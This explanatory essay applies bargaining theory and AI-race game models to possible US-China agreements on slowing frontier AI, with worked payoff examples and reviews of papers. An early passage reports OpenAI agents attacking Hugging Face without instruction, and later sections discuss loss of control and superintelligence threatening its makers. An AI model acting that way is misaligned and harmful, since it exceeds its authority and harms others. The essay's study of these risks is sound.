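# Leverage and commitment in international AI agreements: what bargaining models and arms-control history show

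## What are the two sides bargaining over, and what gives either of them leverage?

An international AI agreement is a deal in which governments accept common duties or limits on the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Proposals range from an emergency telephone line to a complete halt to training more capable systems. Most depend on the United States and China, whose developers build the strongest models. Here, the leader is the state with the most capable AI, together with its developers, and the follower is the state next behind it. The lead is the gap between them, measured in months or in capability. The United States leads at present. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, wrote in testimony to Congress that the best Chinese models lag American ones by "several months or more".

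People who want an international AI agreement disagree about how to get one. Some argue that if the leading country slows down first, it loses its bargaining power, and that pressure on the follower will get it to negotiate. Others argue that pressure creates hostility, and that a leader far enough ahead can no longer make credible promises to the follower. Economists have bargaining models that can test these claims.

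### Amodei's proposal and the replies to it

The dispute took its present form in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

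Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, the United States and its allies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance. He does not insist on that order.

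Amodei's plan is conditional on a slowdown not letting China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He therefore backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A columnist in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* called this a tension that Amodei leaves unresolved, since he wants the country to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In November, Amodei (2026) again asked for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and called a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

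The two demands are arithmetically compatible. Suppose each country would otherwise make twelve months' worth of progress in a year. If American developers limit themselves to nine and the controls hold Chinese developers to six, the American lead grows by three months' worth of progress even though both countries have slowed. But this doesn't explain why the follower would sign an agreement with a government that is working to widen the gap.

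President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which also records attacks on the essay in China's state press. The New Indian Express reports that Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax", and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Trump's objection is stronger against Amodei's second step, in which American companies could slow down before China has agreed to anything, than against a slowdown that both countries begin together.

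An agreement also raises the problem of verification, or how each side checks that the other is complying. Amodei proposes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s. The columnist of The New Indian Express replied that satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Amodei partly concedes this, and lists the difficulty of checking compliance among the obstacles to his third step.

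### Where the talks stand

The two governments are talking all the same, on a much smaller agenda. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI just before Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in late September. The White House then published the results of the summit, including a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described the outcome in much the same way but did not use Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence" or SI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

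Neither account defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to the American public broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then settle on a threshold for notifying each other. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

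The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent set out plans for the next round, in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping decisions under human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

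Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for joint work against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. A day later Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

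Trump went further on 20 November and promised "joint guardrails" with Xi. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China, and found no details on what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quoted Trump as open to "moderate regulations", as long as they do not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Neither KJZZ's nor VOA's reporting on Shenzhen mentions a formal session of the dialogue that was due by November. The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

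The US has put pressure on China while the two sides talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. None of these reports describes an offer to loosen controls in return for Chinese limits on AI. Bessent deliberately kept the pressure and the talks separate. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as insisting that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition".

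### What an agreement could cover

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's third step has four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. A slightly different set of levels, ordered by how much each side would have to give up, fits the current talks.

| Subject | What each side would do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Tell the other government when an AI system causes serious harm | Some secrecy about its own failures |
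| Testing standards | Run agreed tests before it releases a model, and share methods or results | Some time, and some knowledge of how it tests |
| Limits on training | Cap computing power, or the rate at which AI improves AI | Speed, and with it part of its chance to pull ahead or catch up |
| Full pause | Stop training more capable models | All further progress while the pause lasts |

The two governments have agreed in principle to give notice of incidents and have begun to discuss testing. Their understanding on military decisions is separate from the ladder because it covers the use of AI, not its development. In September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the negotiators to start discussing the pace of development too. Most observers thought that was unrealistic. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping slowdown unlikely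 and narrower cooperation possible, and Chan told the French news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### The bargaining model

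"The Bargaining Problem", a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, introduced the standard model of such a situation. Two parties can gain by cooperating but must first agree on how to share the gain. Each party's no-deal payoff is what it expects to get if talks fail. Economists also call this the disagreement point or the outside option. The surplus is how much more the two parties would get in total with a deal than without one.

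Suppose a deal is worth 100 points in total, where points measure everything the two states care about, including safety, income and standing. Without a deal, the leader expects 40 points and the follower 20. Neither will accept less than that, so the surplus they bargain over is the remaining 40. If they split it evenly, each gains 20, and the leader ends with 60 and the follower with 40.

Nash gave a reason for splitting the surplus evenly. He asked what a reasonable outcome should look like and set four conditions. The parties leave no available gain unused. Parties in identical positions get identical shares. The result does not depend on the units in which either party measures its own payoff. And if someone strikes out options that the parties would not have chosen anyway, the result stays the same. He then proved that only one rule meets all four: choose the division that makes the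 product of the two gains as large as possible. With *x* for the leader's share, that means maximising

(*x* − 40) × (100 − *x* − 20) = (*x* − 40) × (80 − *x*).

The product is zero at 40 and at 80 and reaches its peak halfway between them, at 60, where it equals 20 × 20 = 400. An equal division of the whole, 50 each, gives only 10 × 30 = 300. So the leader comes away with more than half, and it does so entirely because it would fare better without a deal. In general,

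leader's share = 50 + ½ × (leader's no-deal payoff − follower's no-deal payoff).

Leverage is the ability to get better terms by changing either side's no-deal payoff or how much it loses by waiting. Under the formula, if the leader can push the follower's no-deal payoff down from 20 to 10, its own share rises from 60 to 65. It gets the same 65 if it raises its own no-deal payoff from 40 to 50, because the split depends only on the difference between the two no-deal payoffs. If a new danger takes 10 points from both sides' no-deal payoffs, the split stays at 60 and 40, although the surplus grows from 40 to 60. A shared fear of runaway AI therefore makes an agreement more valuable without giving either side more leverage. The side that loses more with each month of delay will accept worse terms to finish sooner.

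By the same arithmetic, leverage matters more as the stakes rise. An agreement on incident notice can be roughly represented by the same example at a tenth of the size, with a deal worth 10, no-deal payoffs of 4 and 2, and shares of 6 and 4. Halving the follower's no-deal payoff then gains the leader half a point, compared with five in the full example. If applying that pressure loses the leader 2 points in trade and goodwill, the leader comes out ahead in the large negotiation and behind in the small one. Even the smaller example probably overstates the role of leverage in negotiating a hotline, since neither state improves its place in the race by refusing one. The September agreement is therefore poor evidence for either camp. The two governments settled on incident notice without any visible trade of concessions, which doesn't show how they would bargain over limits on training.

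### Commitment

In Nash's bargaining model, the parties always reach a deal when the surplus is positive, and leverage affects only how they divide it. But much of the argument about AI is over whether there will be any agreement at all, and the model can't explain a failure to agree without further assumptions.

The economist Thomas Schelling added the idea of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A party commits itself when it gives up its freedom to act otherwise, in a way that the other side can see. Suppose the leader could irrevocably commit to refusing any share below 75. The follower would then get 25 with a deal and 20 without one, so it would do best to accept. The leader would gain 15 points over an even split of the surplus. But if both sides commit to incompatible demands, they get no deal.

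Schelling discussed public statements as a bargaining device, because a government that has staked its reputation on a position finds it hard to retreat. Trump's insistence on winning could work this way, but events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that it constrains him only weakly, since he went from "hoax" to "joint guardrails" in about two months.

Commitment matters for promises as much as for threats. Suppose the two sides agree on a deal that gives the leader 60 and the follower 40, and the follower stops its most advanced work. If the leader could then resume in secret and end up with 80, leaving the follower with 10, the follower has little reason to trust the leader's promise to stay at 60. A follower that foresees this will refuse the deal, because it would get 20 without one. The leader then gets 40, and both sides are worse off than if they had made the deal and kept it. This is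 a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. The follower can also be the one tempted to break the deal.

### What the example takes for granted

The split of 60 and 40 assumes that both sides know what each would get without a deal, but they disagree about this. Trump told Fox News that the United States leads "by a lot", while according to McGuire, China still believes it can catch up. Suppose the leader thinks it would get 65 without a deal and the follower thinks it would get 40. Together they would demand at least 105 points out of 100, so no division would satisfy both, even if the true figures are still 40 and 20.

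It also assumes that the parties can divide the value in any proportion and transfer it between them. This is nearly true of many things states bargain over, such as tariffs or farm purchases, but control over a decisive technology may be different. If "whoever wins AI wins" is literally correct, the whole 100 goes to whichever state develops the technology first. The two sides could not share the surplus of 40, because a deal would have to name the winner and leave the loser with 0, which is less than either side expects from taking its chances.

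Because the prize is hard to divide, the leader could keep the technology and give the follower 40 points' worth of market access, chips or income, but this creates a commitment problem. A state with a decisive advantage could stop paying whenever it liked, and the other would have no means to make it resume. The two sides could instead divide computing power or time, which can be split in any proportion. This is one attraction of limits on training. However, a common limit on the pace of training tends to preserve whatever lead exists on the day of signing. The follower would have to accept second place for as long as the limit lasts, and who wins after it ends would remain unsettled.

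How serious this is depends on whether the technology is decisive, and on whether both governments think so. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose tool for manufacturing, medicine, science and public services, rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Gains from such a tool are easy to divide, since a better hospital in one country takes nothing from the other. Trump and Bessent, by contrast, put the winner's advantage at its maximum. A preprint cited by The New Indian Express, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, models a race between two players. In that model, the size of the winner's advantage does more than any other quantity to shrink the range in which any agreement is rational.

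## What does each side expect if there is no agreement?

The no-deal payoffs in the bargaining example, 40 and 20, were arbitrary. If talks fail, both states will probably go on developing AI as fast as they can, so each side's no-deal payoff is what it expects to get from that race. Researchers have modeled the race in several ways and reached different conclusions about whether a deal is worth having and who could get better terms, mostly because they made different assumptions about how dangerous the race is and how much the winner gets.

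### A race with two choices

Suppose each state can race or pause. If both pause, each gets 60 points. The winner of a race gets 100 and the loser 10. A state that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race carries a probability *r* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. A state that races alone can expect 100 × (1 − *r*). If both race, each can expect 55 × (1 − *r*), since 55 is the average of 100 and 10.

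| This state | The other state | This state's payoff | If *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Pauses | 100 × (1 − *r*) | 90 | 50 |
| Races | Races | 55 × (1 − *r*) | 49.5 | 27.5 |
| Pauses | Races | 10 × (1 − *r*) | 9 | 5 |

When *r* is 0.1, a state gets more points by racing than by pausing, whatever the other state does. It gets 90 rather than 60 if the other pauses, and 49.5 rather than 9 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 49.5 each, although each would have got 60 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to pause would need some means of enforcement, because each side could gain 30 points by breaking it while the other kept it.

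When *r* is 0.5, racing against a state that pauses is worth only 50, less than the 60 from a joint pause, so neither side wants to break a joint pause. But pausing alone is worse than joining the race (5 against 27.5), so each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a hare if they doubt the other. The game becomes a stag hunt when *r* rises above 0.4, the point where 100 × (1 − *r*) equals 60.

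Above that threshold, the greater the danger, the less confident a state needs to be that the other will pause. The probability that the other state pauses is *q*. When *r* is just above 0.4, pausing is better only if *q* is close to 1. When *r* is 0.5, the expected payoff is 60*q* + 5(1 − *q*) from pausing and 50*q* + 27.5(1 − *q*) from racing, so pausing is better once *q* exceeds about 0.69. When *r* is 0.8, *q* only has to exceed about 0.18.

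*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. With these payoffs, it would be rational to accept a risk of up to 40%. However, a catastrophe is worth 0 in this example, only slightly less than losing. If it is worth −167 instead, a 15% risk is enough to make a joint pause stable, because 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 167 is about 60.

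### What a lead changes

So far the two states have been equals, and neither has had leverage over the other. Now suppose the leader would win a joint race 80% of the time. Without a catastrophe, the leader could expect 82 points and the follower 28. When *r* is 0.1, these expected payoffs fall to 73.8 and 25.2. The leader still prefers racing to a pause that gives each side 60, so it will sign only if the follower makes up the difference. If the two could divide the 120 points of a joint pause as they liked, an even split of the surplus over racing would give the leader 84.3 and the follower 35.7.

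When *r* is 0.5, the no-deal payoffs are 41 and 14, and the same rule gives the leader 73.5 and the follower 46.5. The risk of catastrophe makes the deal more valuable. It also weakens the leader's bargaining position, because a catastrophe destroys the same fraction of both no-deal payoffs and the leader's is larger. Once *r* exceeds about 0.27, the leader would accept an equal pause without compensation.

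*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, may reasonably run. If both are at the starting line, they should call the race off. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the closer China gets to the United States, the stronger the case for a truce. They also consider a race with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. When the two sides are nearly tied in such a race, extra effort gains very little, and the rival can match it.

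Close competition makes an agreement more desirable but not easier to keep, because a state that prefers a truce to a race may still be tempted to cheat. When *r* is 0.1, for example, two equal states would both gain from a truce, but each would gain more by breaking it.

### What each side knows about the other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that more information can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is just ahead also knows that skipping a few precautions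 could win the race.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information can also make races safer. They modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and varied what each knew about its own and its rivals' capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

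If the talks between the United States and China go beyond notifying each other of incidents, each side will probably learn something about the other's models. China might see less point in taking risks to win if it learned that the American lead is as large as Trump claims, but both countries could rush if they learned that they are nearly level.

### When restraint pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derived a condition for restraint in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to develop it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harm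 from misuse, war and loss of control.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The gain is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this exceeds the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game structured like the stag hunt. With *A* = 100, *B* = 10 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 90 = 27 points, so the normal route is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 27.

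Abraham and her co-authors then let the race run for many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary AI, and they may earn more by a careful route than by a hurried one. Suppose *c* is 20, which leaves a temptation of 7 points, and each country sticks to one route throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the careful route has to earn only about 0.8 points more per round to outweigh the temptation, compared with 7 points more if the chance is 50%. So restraint is easier while both sides think AGI is some way off.

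In this model, a country that expects the other to accelerate does better to accelerate too, however large *c* is, because the damage occurs either way and slowing down alone only reduces its chance of coming first. The same holds in the two-choice example, since 55 × (1 − *r*) is more than 10 × (1 − *r*) for any *r* below 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect". It argues that when the winner takes nearly everything, a worse catastrophe does not deter racing and only widens the range of conditions under which both sides race towards an outcome they expect to be worse than nothing.

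That conclusion depends on the assumption that a state cannot reduce the danger by holding back alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that it can in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the Leuven preprint cited above. In their model of a race to superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if the winner paused. A state that pauses against an equally capable racer still wins about 18% of the time when the technology is fairly predictable, so pausing alone has some chance of preventing a catastrophe.

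They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost of a catastrophe, *C*, against it. If the winner takes everything, their formulas give the thresholds below. In the unequal case, the leader wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice.

| State | Pauses if the other pauses, when *C* exceeds | Pauses even if the other races, when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
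| Leader with a large lead | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower far behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equally matched sides both race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology also lowers them. With a large lead and a *C* of 2, the leader pauses and the follower races in the hope of overtaking it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivalry is only moderate, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

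In the Leuven model, a large lead makes the leader readier to pause, whereas the leader with an 80% chance of winning in the earlier example preferred to race. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that the competition continues safely during a pause and that the leader keeps its odds of winning, while Goldstein and Salib assume that an agreement cancels the contest, so the leader would lose its advantage. Whether a leader has a reason to sign therefore depends as much on the terms of the pause and what happens when it ends as on the leader's no-deal payoff.

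*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that seek only profit and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm develops AI at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. Once the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. A firm's profits rise with its own progress at rate *α* and fall with its rival's progress at rate *β*.

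The model represents the danger of a full-speed race as a single disaster rate with two thresholds. If the rate is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), two firms that start level cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because each can guarantee itself more by racing. If the rate is above (1 − *g*) × *α*, constant racing is not stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the thresholds, constant racing and a permanent slowdown are both stable, as in a stag hunt. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research (a higher *g*) lowers both thresholds, to 0.1 and 0.2 at *g* = 0.9.

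Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. If a firm can hide its progress for time *L*, it can gain a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before the other responds. When *g* is 0.5, hiding for six months gives it a lead of three months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that beyond a certain delay, neither firm can rely on the other to hold back. Their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. In that model, if monitoring is poor enough, both firms can race until disaster is certain.

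### Whether racing is rational

The argument for racing is that the other side will race anyway. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on a path to superintelligence.

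Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose a race but give an example of when it would be rational. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build it. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will choose to build, because that is the smaller risk. But the 20% is the chance without an agreement. If a treaty and inspections brought it below 10%, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

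Katzke and Futerman think a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating. They start from the belief, common among supporters of a race, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. An AI that could defeat a great power's military would also threaten the lives of its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very suddenly to give one state such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions. The race could also provoke a war before any state built superintelligence.

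If they are right, winning is worth less than it appears. In the two-choice example, a joint pause becomes stable when the risk reaches 1 − 60 ÷ (value of winning). Reducing the value of winning from 100 to 70 lowers this threshold from 0.4 to 0.14.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma" (another name for a stag hunt) and that verification could be far from perfect and still support a treaty. Their illustrative payoffs give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above about 11%. In the two-choice example at *r* = 0.5, the threshold was 69%. They are optimistic largely because they make a solo victory worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint, which a government that believes "whoever wins AI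 wins" would not accept. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument is better support for the claim that supporters of a race underrate its dangers than for the claim that those dangers are large enough to justify restraint.

### If the two governments judge the danger differently

All these results depend on what governments believe about the risk and the prize, and nobody has measured either belief well. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same assessment. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of a catastrophe as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs to future work. They argue that people increasingly see losing control as costly, but their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and the safety policies of Western governments, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked.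 We can learn little from this evidence about what Trump believes, and even less about what Xi believes.

In the two-choice example with equal states, suppose one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 50%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would keep a joint pause, but it knows the first will race, so it races too. One government that is sceptical of the risk is therefore enough to start a race that the other considers close to suicidal. A race may start even if neither government is sceptical, as long as each thinks the other is.

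Differences in how much each government values winning can have the same effect. Suppose both put the risk at 30%, but one sees AI as a decisive weapon and values winning at 200, while the other wants it mainly for industry and medicine and values winning at 70. Their risk thresholds are 0.7 and 0.14, so the first prefers to race and the second would keep a joint pause. Judging by Chan's account of Chinese policymakers and by Trump's public statements, the United States would be harder to restrain than China.

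The less frightened government also has more leverage. If one side puts the risk at 10% and the other at 50%, their no-deal payoffs are 49.5 and 27.5, and an even split of the surplus from a joint pause gives them 71 and 49. A government that wants good terms therefore has a reason to play down the danger, as Trump did when he called fear of AI a hoax, whatever he privately believed. But in a stag hunt, each side will pause only if it thinks the other is frightened enough to pause too. Appearing unafraid might therefore win a government better terms in an enforceable deal but also convince its rival that no pause would last.

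## Does a leader that slows down first weaken its own hand?

In a unilateral slowdown, the leader slows its AI development without waiting for the follower to do the same. Critics object that this gives up leverage. They argue that slowing down shrinks the leader's lead, so the follower expects to do better if talks fail and therefore concedes less during them. Each step of this argument could be right or wrong independently of the others.

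### What slowing does to the terms of a deal

In the base example, no-deal payoffs of 40 for the leader and 20 for the follower led to a split of 60 and 40. Suppose the leader slows down until the follower catches up, so that each now expects 30 without a deal. An even split of the surplus then gives each 50. The leader gets 10 points less whether or not the talks succeed.

In that case slowing down brings the leader no benefit, but the usual reason for slowing down is to make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose instead that the smaller lead costs the leader 5 points and gains the follower 10, while the lower risk is worth 5 points to each. The no-deal payoffs become 40 for the leader and 35 for the follower. The leader is no worse off without a deal, but it gets only 52.5 from one. The lower risk doesn't improve the leader's terms, because it raises both sides' no-deal payoffs equally.

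| | No-deal payoffs (leader, follower) | Surplus | Split of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps racing | 40, 20 | 40 | 60, 40 |
| Leader slows, same risk | 30, 30 | 40 | 50, 50 |
| Leader slows, lower risk | 40, 35 | 25 | 52.5, 47.5 |

Worse terms matter only if there is a deal. The leader could still come out ahead if slowing down made a deal more likely, perhaps because the follower took it as a sign of good faith. In the lower-risk case, the chance of a deal would have to rise by a factor of more than 1.6, for example from 30% to above 48%. If the risk stays the same, the chance would have to rise by more than 50 percentage points, and a gesture of good faith seems unlikely to raise it that much.

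Slowing down can even improve the leader's terms, because the leader would lose more than the follower in a catastrophe. In the earlier race, where the leader had an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe was 50%, the leader got 73.5 of the 120 points from a joint pause. If slowing down cuts its chance of winning to 70% but also cuts the risk to 20%, the no-deal payoffs rise from 41 and 14 to about 58 and 30, and the leader's share of a deal rises slightly to 74.4. If the risk falls only to 30%, its share drops to 72.6. So the objection depends heavily on how much a leader can reduce the risk by slowing down on its own. Abraham and her co-authors assumed that it can't reduce the risk at all, while Roussel and colleagues assumed that it can reduce it a good deal.

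### The cost of waiting

Nash's formula leaves out time. The economist Ariel Rubinstein added it in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players have to divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. Whoever refuses makes the next proposal, and they take turns until one accepts. Both players lose something by waiting. A discount factor is one way to represent this loss. With a factor of 0.9, a slice of pie in the next round is worth nine-tenths as much as the same slice now.

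Suppose the leader's factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.8, so the leader is more patient. Let *x* be the leader's share when it makes the proposal and *y* the follower's share when the follower makes it. If the follower refuses, it can get *y* one round later, which is worth 0.8*y* to it now. The leader therefore has to offer 0.8*y* and can keep the rest. By the same reasoning, the follower has to offer 0.9*x* when its turn comes:

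*x* = 1 − 0.8*y* and *y* = 1 − 0.9*x*.

The solution is *x* = 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71%. If the leader is less patient, with 0.8 against the follower's 0.9, it gets 0.1 ÷ 0.28, or about 36%, even though it still makes the first proposal. In both cases the players settle at once, because each can work out what waiting would bring. If they are dividing the surplus of 40 from the base example, the leader ends up with about 69 points when it is the more patient player and 54 when it is the less patient. That difference is larger than the 10 points it lost by giving up its whole lead.

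A leader that stops training before talks begin may become the impatient side instead of the patient one. It then loses part of its lead with each month of talks, which gives the follower a reason to drag the talks out. However, a leader that thinks the race could end in disaster also has a reason to hurry while it keeps racing, because each month adds to that risk. Slowing down reduces the risk and could make the leader more patient. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous the race is.

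The model's exact percentages depend on its assumptions. Rubinstein showed that if each round of delay takes a fixed amount from each side instead of a fraction, a proposer who loses even slightly less per round gets the whole pie. People also don't bargain as the model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning also shaped the results, with players biased towards refusing lopsided offers. The advantage of proposing first can also disappear when the assumptions change. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round, with a small deduction from their payoff that rises with the share. The advantage then passes to the player who responds.

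It also matters when each side collects its no-deal payoff. If the 40 and 20 points are what the two sides earn by racing while they talk, then equally patient sides split the surplus evenly and get about 60 and 40, as in Nash's model. But if a side can collect its no-deal payoff only by walking out for good, two equally patient sides would divide the 100 points almost evenly, and neither would give up 50 points to collect 40 or 20. The leader's threat to walk out would not be credible, so its lead would give it no leverage to lose by slowing down.

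The United States and China are racing while they talk, which is closer to the case in which a lead gives leverage. But what each gains in the meantime also depends on what the other does. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds this dependence to bargaining by having the players play a game in each period without agreement. If the players are patient enough, many outcomes become possible, including long delays even when both are fully rational and fully informed. Rubinstein's model is therefore better evidence that a halted leader would feel time pressure than it is for any particular division of the gains.

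### How fast a lead disappears

The critics' argument starts from the claim that slowing down shrinks the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how quickly this would happen. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances in two ways, by its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered (diffusion). If *F* is the leader's capability and *F*<sub>B</sub> the follower's, the follower's speed is

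*a*<sub>B</sub> × *e*<sup>*γt*</sup> × *φ*(*F*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ *φ*(0) + *δ* × (*F* − *F*<sub>B</sub>).

The first part is the follower's own research. Its speed starts from a base of *a*<sub>B</sub> and grows at rate *γ* as the follower gets more computing power. It also grows with *φ*, which measures how much AI of a given capability helps with research. The second part is diffusion, which closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

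Because diffusion is proportional to the gap, it fades as the follower catches up, and the last stretch depends on slow research of its own. Gan's Proposition 1 holds the follower's own research at a constant speed *a*. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

(1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*) months.

Gan considers a follower that has stayed six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. In the constant-speed version, these figures imply that *δ* is about 0.13 and that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress before the halt. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would need only six months to catch up.

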